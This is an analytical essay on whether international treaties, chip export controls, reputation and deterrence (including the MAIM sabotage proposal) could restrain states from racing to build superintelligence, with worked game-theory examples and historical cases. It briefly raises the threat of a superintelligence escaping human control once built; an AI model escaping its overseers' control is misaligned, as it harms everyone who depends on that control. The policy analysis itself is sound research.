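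A much larger group has endorsed restraint itself. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for going ahead (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories' politics varied unusually widely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

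The American public seems to lean the same way. Readers of plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe, and only 5 percent backed fast, unregulated development. But respondents to such a poll do not have to say what they would give up, or whether they would still want to wait if China went ahead.

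A government that stops alone may lose the race, whereas a signatory loses nothing if a rival country ignores the statement. Governments also disagree about who should judge when it is safe to resume, and "broad scientific consensus" is vague enough that one of them could announce that the condition has been met. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found that the United States and China, the two states that matter most, were moving apart in the same weeks.

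Some advocates of a ban reply that governments disagree only because they do not yet understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence with anything like present methods would be suicide, which no state wants.

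If every government believed that building superintelligence would lead to catastrophe, each would have reason not to build it. Even a 5 percent risk is enough to stop a state that considers catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as victory is good, because the risk then exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the harm of catastrophe. But the argument depends on every capable government holding a belief that many leading researchers reject. *If Anyone Builds It* allows for a leader who is never persuaded, and proposes that an alliance of worried powers change that leader's incentives. Whether the alliance can do this depends partly on how many powers join.

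### The participation threshold

In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players by drawing two lines. They showed what a player gets by cooperating and by defecting, for every possible number of other cooperators. In his many-player dilemma, both lines rise because everybody benefits when more people cooperate, but the line for defecting is always higher. If the lines cross, a player's best choice depends on how many others have already cooperated.

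Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties applies this to states that no world government can compel. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose that each of ten states loses 3.5 by restraining itself, and that each state's restraint is worth 1 to each of the ten. With four members, each member gets 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other three would each lose 3.5 to gain 3 and would stop restraining themselves too, so each member does better to stay. A fifth state already gets 4 without restraining itself and would get only 1.5 as a member, so it stays out. The treaty stops at four members, although each state would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

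Barrett's outsiders are free riders who want the treaty to succeed but would like others to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues see the same temptation in AI safety, where a country or company can let others pay for research. A state that stays outside a superintelligence treaty in order to build superintelligence has a further motive to stay out, because each state that joins is one fewer competitor.

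Suppose that ten states can build superintelligence and that members of a treaty exclude outsiders from trade in chips and technology. A holdout loses 1 for each member that excludes it. Its gain from staying out is 3 when nobody has joined and rises by 0.5 with each member, since its chance of winning improves. When m others have joined, staying out therefore brings a loss of m and a gain of 3 + 0.5m. The state does better by joining once m is greater than 6, the participation threshold.

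| Others who have joined | Cost of exclusion | Gain if each member adds 0.5 | Gain if each member adds 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 13.8 |

When each member adds 0.5, the treaty can end with all ten states in it or none. If nobody has joined, no state wants to be first. If eight have joined, each has seven partners and prefers to stay, and the remaining two want to join. The hard part is gathering the first eight, which they can do by signing a treaty that binds nobody until all eight have ratified it, so that none is restrained alone.

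When each member adds 1.2, recruiting more states gives the holdout more reason to stay out. The holdout is better off outside by 3 when no other state has joined, and by 4.8 when all the others have. Each new member increases the pressure on the holdout, but also raises its chance of being the sole winner, which outweighs the added pressure.

The treaty can fail even if the gain grows more slowly than the pressure. If each member adds 0.6 to the gain, a holdout joins once eight other states are in. If each adds 0.7, a holdout would join only once eleven others were in, and there are only nine others.

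Assuming that a holdout's gain from racing rises steadily with each new member probably makes the treaty look more effective than it would be. Suppose instead that the remaining racers are equally matched and compete for a single prize worth 12. When five of the ten states are members, a holdout is one of five racers, and its chance at the prize is worth 2.4. When eight are members, it is one of two, and its chance is worth 6. It would lose 8 by being excluded, so it joins. But the tenth state has no competitors left. It would gain the full 12 and lose only 9 from exclusion, so it stays out.

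A treaty like this can look like a great success until only one state is left to join. Nine states have joined willingly and none wants to leave, but the tenth keeps building. Any state would rather be the tenth, which gives it a reason to delay joining and hope the others go first.

A holdout's belief about the risk and pressure from other states can reinforce each other. Suppose that the prize of 12 comes from a gain of 20 in a safe win, a loss of 60 in a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12). Without outside pressure, the holdout would stop only if it put the risk above 25 percent. Facing exclusion by nine others, it joins if its estimate rises to 15 percent, because continuing would then be worth only 8. The other states therefore do not have to bring the holdout all the way to their own view of the danger if they can make up the difference with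 pressure.

The numbers are calculated as if all members were alike, but real states differ, so the number of members is a poor guide to the pressure on a holdout. Exclusion by a country that makes advanced chips hurts far more than exclusion by one that buys them. Exclusion also hurts some holdouts much less than others. If the last mover is the United States, nine other states can withhold relatively little that it does not already have.

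### What the Montreal Protocol had that AI lacks

The most successful treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals. A country outside it could have kept making CFCs and sold them to the customers that members had given up. The protocol blocked this by forbidding members to trade in the chemicals, or in products containing them, with non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that when the trade a country loses is worth more than what it gains by free riding, it wants to join as long as it expects others to. The protocol also came into force only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

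Each country that joined closed its market to those still outside, so the trade restrictions made staying out more expensive and stopped the gain from staying out from growing. In the ten-state example, such restrictions would raise the cost of exclusion and reduce the 0.5.

Some holdouts also needed money. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage and now expected poor ones to pay for substitutes. In 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. These countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified.

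Universal membership did not end the cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production for years. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

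AI partly shares the first of these features. Advanced chips are as easy to withhold as CFCs were, and probably harder to replace. But closing markets to a holdout does much less to reduce what it hopes to gain. A CFC producer needed customers in member countries, whereas a state that expects superintelligence to give it power over those countries can manage without selling to them for a while.

Payments could work for AI if the members value restraint enough. In the example where the tenth state is 4.8 better off outside, the nine members could buy its consent by paying 0.54 each. But rewarding the last state to join gives every state a reason to be last. The ozone fund avoided this by basing payments on countries' level of development and consumption of the chemicals, not on how long they had refused. A similar rule for AI could help poorer states, but the most likely last movers are rich.

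The ozone problem was also easier for reasons unrelated to the treaty's design. Companies had or could soon develop substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would give a government the same power. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs was worth the cost to America even if no other country followed. Blomquist and colleagues call states a "privileged group" if they gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do, and suggest that great powers might act this way on some parts of AI safety, such as standards. They could not secure a halt short of superintelligence this way, because no state can hold back on another's behalf.

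Time is the largest difference. CFC-11 emissions took roughly seven years to return to normal after they rose, a tolerable delay because the ozone layer takes decades to recover anyway. A state that secretly worked on superintelligence for seven years might have built it by then.

### Whether a coalition can leave some states out

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The team argues that the halt does not need every country to join, though it accepts that a single careless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's caution. But such a project needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few countries control the supply.

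American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only one that can build the machines for etching the smallest circuits, and on three Korean and American manufacturers for fast memory. China is trying to reproduce each stage but is progressing slowly. The team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips.

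Members would also gather their own chips into monitored data centres, so that an outsider could not rent computing power from them. The chips that outsiders already own would gradually break or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere in the world, to keep their expertise from reaching outsiders. States that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and those that refused would face sanctions, including import bans on their AI services.

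In the ten-state example, this plan reduces the holdout's expected gain. The tenth state stayed out because it was certain to win a prize of 12 once its last competitor left. If it has so few chips that it would succeed only one time in ten, staying out is worth 1.2, and the threat of exclusion, which was too weak before, is now more than enough to make it join.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that countries outside an agreement could still weaken it. Their companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety measures, and those competitors would lobby their own governments to stay out. A few leading researchers might emigrate and make a small programme much more capable than one would expect from its chips. A member could also move forbidden work to a country that nobody monitors.

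Monitoring outsiders is also costly, especially at the start, when few members share the cost of watching many outsiders. If monitoring each outsider costs 1, three members watching seven outsiders pay about 2.3 each, while eight members watching two pay only 0.25 each. Joining early is therefore a bad deal for small countries, and the team expects the great powers to pay for monitoring until others join.

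Better software is a slower threat to the plan. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, that research halves this number every year, and that a holdout has 5,000. The holdout would have enough in a little over four years. If a quarter of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would need more than seven years. If research were also slower, cutting the requirement by only a fifth a year, the holdout's supply would shrink faster than the requirement and it would never have enough. The numbers are invented, but they show why controls on chips cannot last without limits on research. The team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage, but warns that the longer governments wait to make an agreement, the harder it becomes to enforce.

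The argument is convincing for a country with few chips and no way of making more. It does not work for the United States or China, and the team does not claim that it does. It treats both as necessary members and calls it vital that every country with very many advanced chips join. If China stayed out, the coalition could slow it down, but China would still have its existing data centres, many researchers and a strong reason to finish its own supply chain. If the United States stayed out, there would hardly be a coalition, since so much of the control over chips is American.

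## Whether reputation and disapproval can outweigh a lead

Controls on chips could slow the United States or China but probably couldn't stop either, so other states would need to be able to withhold something else the two value, perhaps trust and goodwill. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, yet states keep most of the treaties they sign. Many scholars of international law think states do this largely to protect their reputations.

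### How disapproval reaches a government

If a government breaks an AI agreement, others may refuse to sign the next one with it, or demand more inspections first. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster distinguishes a reputation for keeping obligations from a reputation as a "good global citizen". A state can honour every treaty it has signed and still be unpopular for refusing to join others, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Similarly, a state that refused to join an AI agreement might be disliked, but other states would have no new reason to doubt its word.

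Other states can also threaten to withhold something unrelated that the government wants, such as a trade deal or an alliance. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, call this linkage and distinguish it from reputation. Partners who lose trust in a state cooperate less wherever its next breach would hurt them, while partners who use linkage cooperate less wherever doing so will hurt the offender. The United States, for example, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but did not threaten to shut China out of environmental or arms agreements. Linkage works on holdouts as well as defectors, and excluding non-members from trade is one form of it.

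Disapproval can also come from inside a country, where voters may punish the government and scientists may refuse to take part. American officials were already considering public opinion in 1950, when NSC 68, an influential policy paper quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. It said that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just.

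These pressures reduce what a government expects to gain. A norm can restrain it more strongly, because officials who regard an act as unthinkable never work out what they would gain from it. If such a norm existed against building superintelligence, it might restrain even a state that was sure of winning.

Governments also defend their reputations. According to Morse and Pratt (2019), an accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident, then plays down its seriousness or promises to respect the rules in future. They illustrate this with accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel. A state accused of training a forbidden AI model could call it an ordinary commercial product, and outsiders might struggle to prove otherwise.

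### What a decisive win does to a repeated game

Reputation matters only if a state expects to deal with others again. Suppose two states decide in every round whether to hold back, and each gets 3 a round while both do. A state that cheats successfully gets 5 in that round. Its rival then stops holding back, and both get 1 in every later round. The discount factor is 0.9, so a state values a payoff in the next round at 90 percent of the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away at 81 percent.

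A payoff of x in every round, starting now, is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. If it starts in the next round, it is worth 9x. Restraint is therefore worth 10 × 3, or 30, and cheating is worth 5 + (9 × 1), or 14. Both states keep their promise. For any discount factor δ, restraint holds when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A state keeps its promise if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

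But this assumes that the rival can still retaliate. Suppose instead that cheating brings a permanent win with probability d. The winner gets 5 in every later round, which is worth 45. If the cheat does not win, both states race and get 1 a round, which is worth 9. Cheating is now worth

5 + 45d + 9(1 − d) = 14 + 36d

Restraint holds while this is no more than 30, so d can be at most 16/36, or about 44 percent.

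The model can also include a reputational penalty of 1 a round, starting in the round after the cheating. If the penalty persists after a win, it reduces the value of cheating by 9, to 5 + 36d, and the limit on d rises to 25/36, or about 69 percent. If a winner no longer needs anybody's trust, the penalty applies only when cheating fails to win. The reduction is then 9(1 − d), so cheating is worth 5 + 45d and the limit is 25/45, or about 56 percent.

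The table shows how these limits move when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| | No reputational cost | Cost ends with a win | Cost persists after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44% | 56% | 69% |
| A win pays 10 a round | 20% | 28% | 31% |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | 29% | 43% | 54% |
| Restraint pays 1.5 a round | 3% | 22% | 28% |

If the reputational penalty ends when a state wins, no penalty is large enough to restrain a state that is certain to win. Restraining a state with a 90 percent chance of winning would take a penalty of about 18 a round, six times the payoff from restraint. If the penalty continues after the win, about 2.2 a round would restrain even a state that is certain to win. A state with superintelligence might still want willing allies and customers, but a government that expects to dictate terms to everyone has little reason to think it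 will need them.

This example assumes that the rival never forgives a violation. Downs and Jones find few if any cases of states punishing a violation by ending a treaty and refusing ever to make a similar one. They imagine oil producers who abandon their agreement after one member overproduces. Eventually the offender points out that it has already lost more than it gained and that the quarrel now hurts everybody. The others have good reason to accept a new deal, and a state that foresees this has less to fear from cheating. In the original example with no reputational cost, the limit on d falls from 44 percent to about 21 percent if the rival returns to joint restraint after five rounds of racing, and to about 7 percent if it returns after two.

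### Why a state has several reputations

The reputational loss of 1 a round is a third of what the state gains from restraint. A single violation would cause a loss that large only if it damaged the state's standing in many other dealings. Downs and Jones doubt that it usually does. They compare a state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. A neighbour who has known him since childhood will stop trusting him with computers but may still let him look after the house.

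In the same way, they argue, a violation should lower trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect how hard it is to comply with both, and the offender values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A recession may tempt a government to raise tariffs without affecting its compliance with an arms treaty. Other states notice such differences, so a state ends up with several reputations.

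If a government broke an AI agreement to win a decisive lead, its partners might trust it less on military technology. They would have little reason to expect it to cheat on fishing or aviation treaties, which don't offer the same temptation. If the reputational penalty in the original example were 0.1 a round instead of 1, it would raise the limit on d only from 44 percent to 46 or 47. Downs and Jones add that in areas such as trade, where states can withhold benefits from a particular partner, reputation protects powerful states the most because others value dealing with them. The likely last movers on AI are among the most valuable partners.

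A good record may also reveal little about what a state will do when it has the most to gain from cheating. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which the value of cheating changes from round to round and is hidden from the other player. A player can build trust while the stakes are low and exploit it when they are high. A state could likewise obey an AI agreement for years and break it once a single step offered a lasting lead.

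*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that violations affecting security carry a larger penalty than exclusion from future treaties, because other states may also treat them as evidence that the offender is a threat. Exclusion alone might not matter to a state when the stakes are high. On AI, other states might respond by arming themselves or forming an alliance, which a government would fear more than a bad reputation. They would still have to see the violation early enough for their response to matter.

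### Whether treaties change behaviour or sort states

High rates of compliance do not prove that treaties restrain anybody, because states may sign only what they already intend to do. Political scientists have debated this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not reward them for signing or punish them for refusing. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and attributed this to the harm that breaking a legal promise would do to its reputation.

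Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 percent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent over about four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to sign after they had removed their restrictions, so signing was partly a result of removing them.

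Some of the reasons governments sign, such as a commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates their influence from the pattern of who signs and who complies. She concluded that these reasons accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that standard methods attribute to the treaty. The remaining effect was a 13-percentage-point reduction in the chance of restrictions during a country's first year without them, and almost nothing after that.

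Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that treaties can do both. A government that intends to comply may later be tempted to stop, and having signed gives it a reason to resist. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicts almost perfectly which countries have signed, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection but kept her other choices, the estimated first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so selection explained much less of the disagreement than she had claimed.

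They then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching them on past restrictions, income, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small, and matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. The reply weakens von Stein's estimate more than it weakens her point that governments choose which promises to make. T. Camber Warren and co-authors later found that the effect of Article VIII also depends on whether the government has since moved to the left or right. A promise by one American president may therefore do less to restrain the next.

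A treaty that only sorts states could still help with AI by showing each state whether its rival intends to hold back. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is sincere. If 90 percent of sincere states would sign a treaty and 30 percent of insincere ones would, seeing the rival sign raises the government's estimate to 75 percent. If intrusive entry conditions cut the share of insincere states that sign to 10 percent, the estimate rises to 90 percent. The state in the first section's example, which dreaded falling behind, needed to be about 84 percent sure, so only the stricter treaty would be enough.

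Countries that want to impose currency restrictions gain little by pretending they don't, but a state that hopes to build superintelligence in secret could gain a great deal by signing a treaty, because its rivals would then hold back. It might therefore accept burdensome entry conditions. A treaty can sort sincere states from insincere ones only if its conditions would set an insincere state back more than it hopes to gain, or if they make secret work very difficult.

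### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains only part of this, because several nuclear powers have fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald compares how American leaders decided whether to use the bomb against Japan in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars. She argues that a moral taboo developed after Hiroshima and repeatedly dissuaded leaders from using the bomb.

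Self-interest could also explain the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald acknowledges that a rationalist would consider a convention against their use plainly sensible, because they are uniquely destructive and no defence against them is possible. The tradition may also suit the most powerful states, which can win most wars without nuclear weapons. The United States defeated Iraq quickly by conventional means in 1991, so it gave up little by showing restraint. The case shows that a norm can coexist with a modest military temptation, but not that it would withstand a great one.

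*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how the American public would respond to a stronger temptation to use nuclear weapons. Participants read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version of the story.

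When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, about 19 percent of Americans preferred the nuclear one. That rose to about 39 percent when the conventional strike had a 70 percent chance of success, and to just over half when it had a 45 percent chance. Many Americans were thus willing to use nuclear weapons when avoiding them made success less likely. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. People with that fear are weighing consequences, which a true taboo would stop them from doing.

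In a follow-up describing a war with Iran, Sagan found that 60 percent of Americans supported a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers in a ground war (Harvard Crimson, 2017). Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the researchers' conclusion that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime.

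People do seem to have some aversion to the weapon itself. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin that varied the civilian deaths, the effectiveness of the strike and the type of weapon. The type of weapon affected people's judgements even when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Participants also preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. However, Stanford CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* notes that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they meet in press reports. A government that describes racing for superintelligence as self-defence might win over many voters who now tell pollsters that they want to wait.

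None of these surveys directly refutes Tannenwald, who studies what leaders do. Participants who approve of a hypothetical strike don't have to order it or answer to allies for it. But if voters would accept nuclear use whenever it looked useful enough, something other than fear of voters must be restraining leaders.

The taboo also discourages states only from using nuclear weapons, and nine states still own them. States can tolerate each other's unused bombs because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. A superintelligence might escape control as soon as somebody built it, so building is the stage that matters most, and a norm that forbade only its use could come too late.

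### Landmines

Many armies gave up antipersonnel mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, largely because mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

Campaigners stigmatized antipersonnel mines so successfully that the treaty banning them influenced some states outside it. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared, and the number of countries making them fell from more than fifty to around a dozen. The United States hardly used them after 1991, and in 2014 it pledged not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump relaxed that policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024. Because the United States had not joined the treaty, each president could decide how much weight to give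 the stigma.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined and was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect that December, and those of Finland and Poland early in 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. All five are democracies with good records on international law, and they judged that being able to slow an invasion mattered more than avoiding public criticism from humanitarian organisations and other members.

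In the repeated game, the change resembles the last row of the table. Restraint was worth less to these countries because their most dangerous neighbour was not showing any, and the harm to their reputation from leaving was no longer enough to keep them in the ban. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat did not lead every country to leave. Norway had hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and probably had more prestige invested in the ban.

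The five countries left legally, since the treaty allows a member to withdraw with six months' notice, and they could reasonably ask others to trust their word in future. But a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing member is at war, so a country that fears an invasion has to leave before one begins. A similar clause in an AI agreement might unintentionally lead states to leave at the first sign of a crisis, in case they could not leave later.

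### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, and the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him within days. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

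No worldwide treaty bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Scientists who defied the consensus would also risk losing funding, colleagues and the right to publish. Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He Jiankui's experiments, although commercial interest has revived. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

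China did not protect He, although he had put it ahead of every other country in the technique. The lead was worth little because edited children would take decades to grow up, and a handful of them would not change the balance of power. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can also often screen embryos instead. Governments therefore gave up little by agreeing with their scientists. Since no state had a strong reason to resist the stigma, it is hard to tell how much effect it had.

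He Jiankui's case also shows a weakness of disapproval as a deterrent. He kept the pregnancies from the public until after the twins' birth, so the outcry came too late to prevent the experiment. The outcry may well have discouraged imitators, but that would be little comfort if the first violation brought a lasting and decisive lead.

### When the prize is large

In these cases, restraint was most secure where breaking it offered the least. Hardly any state sees a strategic gain in gene-edited babies. Mines offered a moderate gain, and several states returned to them when they felt more threatened. In the surveys on nuclear use, support for using the weapons rose with the military advantage. Three cases can't establish a law, but they fit the repeated game, in which reputation is less likely to outweigh a larger or more probable win. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive lead, it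 would be a larger temptation than any of the three.

The threat of a damaged reputation, like the threat of a renewed race in the model by Abraham and colleagues, also deters less as superintelligence comes closer and d rises. A norm would therefore have to become strong enough early on that officials would not reconsider it each time AI improved.

Stigma would also need a clear line between permitted and forbidden AI. The birth of a baby from an edited embryo or the explosion of a bomb leaves little doubt about what happened. Permitted and forbidden AI systems are trained on the same chips with many of the same methods, so a government can move towards the line in small steps and dispute each accusation. Exceeding a cap on computing power would be easier to stigmatize than building "unsafe AI".

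Scientists may be easier to influence than governments. An advanced AI project needs many skilled people, and some might refuse to join or report the project if they thought their profession would never forgive them for taking part. At present, building more capable AI brings researchers money and admiration, so a stigma would have to reverse their incentives. A state that treated the project as a matter of national survival could also offer them secrecy and honours at home, whatever colleagues abroad thought.

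Like exclusion from trade, disapproval has more effect on a government that already fears the technology. If a breakthrough in the original example has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −20 in every later round, the average payoff after a breakthrough falls from 5 a round to (0.95 × 5) − (0.05 × 20), or 3.75. Without any reputational penalty, the government now keeps its promise up to a 65 percent chance of a breakthrough, instead of 44 percent. A penalty of 1 a round that ends with the breakthrough raises the limit to 74 percent. If the government puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, it keeps its promise even when it is certain of a breakthrough and faces no reputational penalty. A government that sees no risk keeps its promise only up to a 44 percent chance of a breakthrough, or 56 percent with the penalty, and other states would need something stronger than disapproval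 to restrain it.

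## What threats can deter a defector

A government that sees no danger in superintelligence, and expects that it soon won't need anyone's goodwill, may still keep an agreement if it thinks the other parties would stop it from breaking out. A breakout is an advance past the agreed limit that the other parties don't respond to in time. To deter one, they must make success unlikely or the consequences of failure severe.

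### How likely failure has to be

Let G be what a defector gains over compliance if its breakout succeeds, and let L be what it loses, again compared with compliance, if the others stop it. If they stop it with probability q, an attempt is worth (1 − q)G − qL and compliance is worth 0. The attempt does not pay when

q ≥ G/(G + L)

This has the same form as the earlier threshold W/(W + D), at which fear of catastrophe alone makes a state stop, but here the danger comes from other governments instead of the technology.

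Suppose the gain from success, G, is 4 and the loss from failure, L, is 1, because a state that fails loses little except the money it spent. To deter it, the others then need an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If they add a sanction that raises L to 4, a 50 percent chance is enough.

To stop a breakout, the other states must detect it in time, decide to act, and succeed. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, a 70 percent chance of acting once they know, and an 80 percent chance of success if they act. The chance of all three, q, is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 percent. That is just enough to deter a breakout with the sanction, but far too little without it. Better inspections could not make up the difference, because if governments are only 70 percent likely to act, q would be only 70 percent even if detection and success were certain.

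A defector that fails may also try again. With q at 50 percent and L at 1, each attempt is worth 1.5 to it, so it has an incentive to keep trying. Over three attempts, it has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Leaders do not always choose the option with the highest expected value. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that cautious leaders might hold back even when the odds favour an attempt, but that fear of a rival's breakthrough could make them reckless.

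### Four ways to respond

The other parties can withhold chips and cloud computing, impose wider economic sanctions, resume their own AI programmes, or sabotage or attack the defector's project.

| Threat | Speed | Cost to the sender | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and cloud access | Immediate for cloud access, years for chips | Lost sales, mostly for a few companies | Low |
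| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade, very high against a large economy | Low to moderate |
| Resuming one's own programme | Months | Return of the dangers of the race | Moderate |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours to months | Small at first, enormous if the target retaliates | High |

A defector under a chip embargo can still use the chips it already has. The threat of an embargo also loses force once carried out, because the target starts building its own supply chain. The United States already restricts exports of its best chips to China, so it can threaten to withhold only what it still sells. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain a technology permanently, and that they can become less effective even if nobody relaxes them. He finds that raising the cost of a capability mainly changes the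 decisions of those who were nearly indifferent to acquiring it. A state that expects to win a lasting lead is far from indifferent, so higher costs are less likely to deter it.

The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of some 200 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape thought that very few of those successes held up. Both counts probably understate the effect of threats, since they leave out governments that gave in before sanctions were imposed. But sanctions usually take effect slowly, and a state that hopes to finish in six months can plan to outlast them. A sanction belongs in L only if it would continue after the defector failed. If the other states would lift it as soon as the project stopped, it would deter very little.

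The most credible threat is to resume the race. In most of the AI race models described earlier, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so a government could carry out the threat without acting against its own interest. The threat is strongest when it comes from a country that was ahead when it stopped and can overtake the defector, and weak when it comes from a country far behind. It also requires keeping researchers and data centres ready, which shortens the time any country would need to break out of the agreement. Carrying out the threat would bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to remove.

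### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Attack is the only threat that could stop an advanced project within days, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built the best-known deterrence proposal around it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and reason as follows:

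1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could destroy them. Either outcome threatens its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals will therefore not wait for the project to finish. They will try to disable it first.
3. They are able to do so, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
4. A state that understands this expects its bid for dominance to fail, so it does not make one.

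The possible responses form an escalation ladder: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities. The lower rungs give the target a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain what would provoke a response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

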